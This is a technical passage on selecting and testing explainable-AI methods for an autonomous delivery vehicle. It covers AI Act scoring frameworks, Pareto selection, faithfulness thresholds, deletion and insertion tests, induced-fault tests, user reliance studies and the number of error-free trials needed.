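- A bank executive receives a surrogate model of the whole system.

Some branches end in a question mark, which usefully shows where the accompanying toolkit had no method. Other branches end with many methods. Arya and colleagues place heat maps, LIME, SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) and counterfactuals in the same class. An engineer who wants to know why the person score was 0.31 would reach that class and still have to choose among methods that can give conflicting results. The tree also has no branch for speed or faithfulness.

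*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches methods to audiences. For example, it recommends gradient-based attributions for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for auditors, operators and the people a decision affects. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) instead uses the application and the audience to choose which of six criteria matter most. For safety-critical and autonomous systems, it emphasises robustness to small changes in the input and "verifiability", which means that experts can compare the explanation with what they already know. It considers faithfulness essential in every application. If so, only faithful methods should enter the comparison, because no other quality could make up for a lack of faithfulness.

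### Scores for the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each legal duty, the framework gives a property a weight λ of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the law requires it only partly. With each rating divided by 5, the calculation is:

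group score = Σ(λ × rating) / Σλ

total = average of the group scores

A method gets a total score of zero if it works at the wrong scope or stage, for example if it explains single decisions when the law requires documentation of the whole system.

The method called Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output. For Article 86, which concerns explanations of individual decisions, its scores are:

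- **Faithfulness:** ratings of 4 and 3, both mandatory, give 0.70.
- **Robustness:** a rating of 1 for stability (mandatory) and 3 for resistance to manipulation (partial) gives (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33.
- **Complexity:** a rating of 5 for brevity gives 1.00.

The average is 0.68, the second-highest total:

| Duty in the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
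| Information and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP builds a set of rules using Shapley values. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how a model's average output changes with one feature.

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which is mandatory under the framework. Its top rating for brevity makes up for this in the average.

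The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every rating after reviewing the literature. In a sensitivity test, they raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found no change in the rankings, but they did not vary the ratings.

A one-point change to a single rating can alter the Article 86 ranking. If Anchors had received 4 for brevity instead of 5, its total would have been 0.61 and it would have dropped from second place to fifth. No one-point change to a single rating would cost SHAP first place. However, its ratings of 5 for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the commonly used approximations can be less faithful. With faithfulness ratings of 3, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors.

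Sovrano and colleagues present the totals as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. For the delivery vehicle, the totals could help in choosing a method for the detector, but they do not cover replanning or the analysis of braking limits.

### Keeping the options that no other beats

A Pareto selection compares options on each criterion separately, without combining the criteria into one total. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The software keeps only the options that no other option beats.

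Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, apply this rule to explanations on very small processors. For a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions, they compared 67 versions of heat maps on fidelity (their measure of faithfulness), stability under small changes to the image, and estimated resource use. A language model first proposed up to five methods for each of three sets of priorities, and fixed rules removed those that did not fit the processor.

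| Priority | Versions compared | Versions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use | 45 | 12 |
| Balance of all three criteria | 45 | 13 |
| Low cost on the device | 55 | 16 |

The final choice for all three priorities included CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. It had the highest fidelity, 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required the least computation.

However, the versions kept also included heat maps that hardly changed from one image to the next. These had a perfect stability score of 1.000 but a fidelity of only 0.05. The Pareto rule can't remove such a map if no other map with the same stability is better on fidelity or cost. Dehghani and colleagues warn that surviving the Pareto selection does not show that an explanation is good. Their rules for the final choice required the highest available fidelity for clinical use and a fidelity of at least 0.70 for the other two priorities.

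Most of these scores come from measurements on 2,004 test images, so expert ratings have much less influence than in the legal framework. No clinician reviewed the heat maps. The developers' decisions still affect the result. They calculated computing demand as 85 per cent running time, measured on a different computer from the intended one, and 15 per cent estimated memory. The choice of language model also mattered, as four of the methods GPT-4.1 mini proposed for clinical use fitted the processor, compared with two from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

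### The trouble with weighted rankings

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a tool that filters a list of 113 methods by properties such as data type and scope. The tool then ranks the remaining methods with ten formulas and combines the rankings. One formula is a weighted sum, in which a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another.

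In one example, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated three methods for explaining why a model had labelled an image as hateful, and LIME ranked first. All five criteria measured the raters' opinions. The criterion with the largest weight, 0.476, was whether the explanation gave people more confidence in the model's decision, so a method that produced persuasive but false explanations could have ranked first.

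Another study compares four methods for explaining credit decisions on 23 criteria. SHAP ranked first with the original weights, but LIME ranked first in 81.5 per cent of 200 runs with altered weights, and the paper concludes that LIME is the more robust choice. That conclusion is doubtful because the test added or subtracted the same amount, up to 0.4, for every criterion and then rescaled the results. The average weight was only about 0.043 (1/23), so the larger changes made all the criteria almost equally important. The test therefore mainly shows that LIME ranks first when all the criteria have similar weights.

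Calculating weights from the data can hide a failure that all the methods share. In a diabetes example, the tool gave more weight to criteria on which the three methods differed, and none to those on which they all had the same score. If every candidate were equally unfaithful, faithfulness would get no weight and the tool would still select one of them as the best.

To prevent this, the manufacturer should first reject every method that falls below the minimum threshold for any requirement, then use weights or a Pareto selection to choose among the rest.

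### Five answers in two seconds

Suppose that a remote operator has to decide whether the delivery vehicle may continue after the contact, and must have answers to five questions within 2 seconds:

1. Would a higher braking limit have prevented the contact?
2. Why did the planner keep the lane rather than move over?
3. What did each manoeuvre cost?
4. How close was the person score to its threshold?
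5. Did the camera and the lidar agree about the object?

Five methods are available, and the vehicle's computer can run only one at a time:

| Method | Questions it answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A: solves the braking problem again | 1 | 0.6 s |
| B: plans again with the foil | 2 and 3 | 0.9 s |
| C: fills in text templates from the logs | 3 and 4 | 0.1 s |
| D: language model that reads all the logs | 1 to 4 | 1.5 s |
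| E: compares camera and lidar detections | 5 | 0.2 s |

Methods D and E together cover everything in 1.7 seconds, while A, B, C and E take 1.8 seconds. D and E would therefore be the better choice based on coverage and speed.

The requirement also demands an error rate below 5 per cent on each question. In tests, D gives the correct answer to one of its questions only 80 per cent of the time, while the other methods make no errors. A weighted sum could still favour D, because a language model writes fluent answers:

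| Set | Correct answers on the weakest question (weight 0.5) | Readability (weight 0.3) | Share of time left (weight 0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.715 |
| A, B, C and E | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.670 |

Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would reverse the order, with sums of 0.70 and 0.72, even though the methods would be the same. D would still be wrong about that question one time in five.

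With a threshold, the choice no longer depends on the weights. D is excluded, and A is then the only method left for question 1, B for question 2, C for question 4 and E for question 5. The only set that passes is therefore A, B, C and E.

For larger collections of methods, software can search for the best set. If xᵢ is 1 when the set includes method i and 0 when it does not, and tᵢ is the method's running time, the problem is:

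minimise Σtᵢxᵢ

subject to Σtᵢxᵢ ≤ 2, with at least one selected method for every question

This calculation includes only methods that have passed the faithfulness threshold. It should use times close to the slowest the manufacturer expects, because if only the average times added up to 1.8 seconds, many answers would arrive late.

B and C both answer question 3, so comparing their answers is a useful check. C reads the costs from the log, while B runs the planner again. If the two disagree, the vehicle should withhold the answer.

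If no set passes, the manufacturer can give the operator some of the answers later, install a faster computer or record more information while driving. A computer that could run all the methods in parallel at full speed would need only 0.9 seconds for A, B, C and E, compared with 1.5 seconds for D and E. Lowering the faithfulness threshold would be the wrong solution, because a false answer would make the operator's decision just as dangerous as before.

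### Deletion and insertion scores

Developers often test the faithfulness of a heat map by changing the image in the order the map suggests. Dehghani and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They divide the image into 196 patches and rank these by their values in the heat map.
2. For the deletion score, they replace the patches with blurred versions, starting with the most important, and record the class score as they go.
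3. For the insertion score, they start with a blurred image and restore the original patches in the same order.
4. They calculate the area under each curve.

If the map marks the right regions as important, the class score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. A good map therefore has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

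For example, suppose a detector gives an unobstructed pedestrian a person score of 0.80, and an engineer blurs the image in five equal steps. In the order given by the heat map, the score falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, so the area under the score curve is 0.25. In a random order, it falls to 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, and the area is 0.47. The difference suggests that the heat map highlights regions that affect the score.

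The test's main weakness, which D-RISE shares, is that the altered images look unlike the training data. The person score may fall because of the edges between the blurred squares rather than the loss of the legs or head. A D-RISE map may even do well in the test because the detector responds to both kinds of alteration in the same unnatural way.

An engineer can reduce the problem by repeating the test with different replacements, such as blur, average colour and pixels from the surrounding road. If the ranking of the heat maps changes with the replacement, the test can't establish which map is better. Retraining the detector on altered images would make them familiar, but the results would then apply to a different detector. Paired recordings with and without boxes avoid the problem because both images are real.

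The missed pedestrian also needs a different version of the test. The boxes the pedestrian was carrying lowered the person score, so removing them should raise it, but a rise counts as a failure under a standard deletion score. Dehghani and colleagues rank patches by absolute value, which mixes regions that raised the score with regions that lowered it. The maintenance engineer's requirement is to replace only the regions that lowered the score, which avoids this mixing.

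Combining several such scores may add less information than it appears to. Dehghani and colleagues average three measures: the insertion area, the deletion area and the average drop in the class score during deletion. The deletion area and the average drop describe the same curve, so they add up to about 2.3 in each of the representative results. The combined score therefore counts deletion twice and insertion once.

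### Faults with known causes

Deletion scores apply to one heat map, but the operator and the passenger receive an account of the whole event. To test that account, engineers can cause faults deliberately and check whether the explanation names the right one, as the developers of HEXAR did with their household robot. For the delivery vehicle, they could use a dummy and a closed road:

| Test | Result | Correct explanation |
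|---|---|---|
| Force the label "light debris" until 10 m | Contact at 2 m/s | The detector recognised the person too late |
| Limit braking to 1.5 m/s², with recognition at 20 m | Contact at 2 m/s | The brakes fell short of their specification |
| Raise the debris penalty to 7, with real debris ahead | The vehicle moves over | The planner's cost setting changed |
| Introduce no fault, but reveal the dummy at 8 m | Contact at 4 m/s | The vehicle had too little room, and no component failed |
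| Repeat the first test with the controller's clock 0.1 s slow | Contact at 2 m/s | The detector recognised the person too late, and the logs disagree about time |

The first two tests end at the same contact speed, so an explainer can't succeed by associating each speed with a fault. Without the fourth test, an explainer that always reports a fault would get a perfect result.

Engineers should run each test again without the fault they introduced, to confirm that the fault caused the result. If the vehicle still touches the dummy, the supposed cause was not necessary and the test's answer key is wrong. The programme should also include combinations of faults, and some faults that no explainer covers, for which the correct answer is "the cause is not yet known".

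Testers should count wrong causes separately from missing ones, because the passenger's requirement tolerates some missing causes but no wrong ones.

### What people predict and accept

A true explanation can still mislead someone who misunderstands it, so the manufacturer also needs tests with users. Such tests are less common than they should be. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. It excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users, 39 because the evaluation did not cover the explanation, and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. After further exclusions, 82 remained.

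Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to understanding. In a study by Amitai and colleagues, most participants ranked the most effective combination last. Prediction tasks measure understanding more directly. Testers show people an explanation of one event and ask what the vehicle will do in another. For example, after reading that the detector mistook a person carrying boxes for debris, a participant might predict whether it would recognise someone pushing a loaded trolley at 20 m. The testers find the correct answer by running the detector. They also need a control group that receives only a description of the event, because some people would predict correctly without any explanation.

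Reliance tasks measure whether people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude and may not affect what people do. Dehghani and colleagues cite research on medical decision support which found that explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

The two kinds of error need separate measurements. Suppose that remote operators check 100 labels, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong:

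| Decision | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts a correct label | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Operator accepts a wrong label | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Operator makes the right decision | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In this invented example, the explanations raise the number of right decisions from 76 to 80. The operators would probably also report more trust, since they accept 92 labels instead of 72. But they also accept 80 per cent of the wrong labels, up from 40 per cent. If the wrong labels include missed pedestrians, the explanations have made the vehicle more dangerous.

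A manufacturer should set a separate limit on over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept. The test must contain enough wrong outputs to measure this share, usually more than people would see in normal use. Participants may become unusually cautious if they notice many errors, so a longer trial with realistic error rates is a useful check. Participants should resemble the intended users, because students' ratings of a heat map would be weak evidence about how remote operators use one under time pressure.

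### How many error-free trials are enough

The 3/n rule behind the passenger's requirement is only an approximation. For an exact figure, suppose that the true error rate is 5 per cent. The chance of n independent answers without an error is then 0.95ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

So 58 error-free trials are not quite enough, and 59 are. Stricter limits need many more:

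| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

Even a good explainer can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 1 per cent has only about a 55 per cent chance of answering correctly 59 times in a row. Allowing one error makes a good explainer more likely to pass, but the test then needs 93 trials.

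The testers have to choose between these plans in advance. If they aim for 59 error-free trials but extend the test to 93 when they see one error, an explainer with an error rate of 5 per cent has about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing instead of at most 5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. As in the HEXAR tests, repeated questions about one recording do not count as independent, because a single gap in the log, such as a missing person score, may make every answer wrong.

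A common approximation for the number of independent trials is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of questions for each recording, and ρ is the correlation between the results for the same recording. Suppose testers ask three questions about each of 20 recordings and all 60 answers are correct. If ρ is 0.8, the answers count as about 23 independent trials, which rule out error rates above roughly 12 per cent. If the results for each recording always agree, the answers count as 20 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 14 per cent.

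The remote operator's five questions therefore require at least 59 separate recordings. Testers can ask all five questions about each recording, which gives 59 trials per question, but they must not report the 295 answers as independent trials. Recordings from the same street on the same afternoon may also share a cause of error, such as low sun. The result applies only to the conditions the testers sampled, so 59 daytime recordings do not support a claim about driving at night.

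### What to retest after a change

Test results apply to the versions of the vehicle and its explainers that were tested. Expert ratings may not reflect this. The legal framework, for example, rates SHAP 5 for faithfulness whichever detector it explains, but SHAP's accuracy on the delivery vehicle could change with the next version of the detector.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again |
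|---|---|---|
| New detector model | Heat maps may be less faithful, concept vectors may have moved, and confidence values may be wrong | Paired recordings, deletion and model-randomisation tests, perception faults, and users' predictions |
| New or repositioned camera or lidar | Old recordings may not represent what the sensor now measures, and the sensors may be out of alignment | All detector tests with new recordings, sensor comparisons, clocks and time limits |
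| New log format | Explainers may misread units, names or missing values | Every explainer that reads the log, replays of old events, the integrity check and a sample of induced faults |
| New explainer or language model | Answers and wording may differ | All induced faults, time limits and user tasks |

A change in the log format can cause false explanations even when the vehicle drives as before. Suppose the new format stores the person score as a percentage, so that 0.31 becomes 31. An explainer that still uses a threshold of 0.50 would wrongly report that the detector had recognised the person, because 31 is above the threshold. To find such errors, engineers can convert old logs to the new format and check that the explanations stay the same.

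When engineers replace the detector model, the planner's explainer may need no changes, but they still have to test the complete account. The planner's text templates could lack a phrase for a new label such as "person with load". Small changes in speed also matter because the remote operator's four methods leave only 0.2 seconds to spare. If replanning slowed from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, the total would be 2.1 seconds and no set would meet the requirement.

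Engineers can use a fixed collection of old events to check for new errors after every update, but not as continuing evidence of the error rate, because they will have corrected the explainers with those events in mind. To make a new claim that the error rate is below 5 per cent, they need 59 recordings that weren't used in development.
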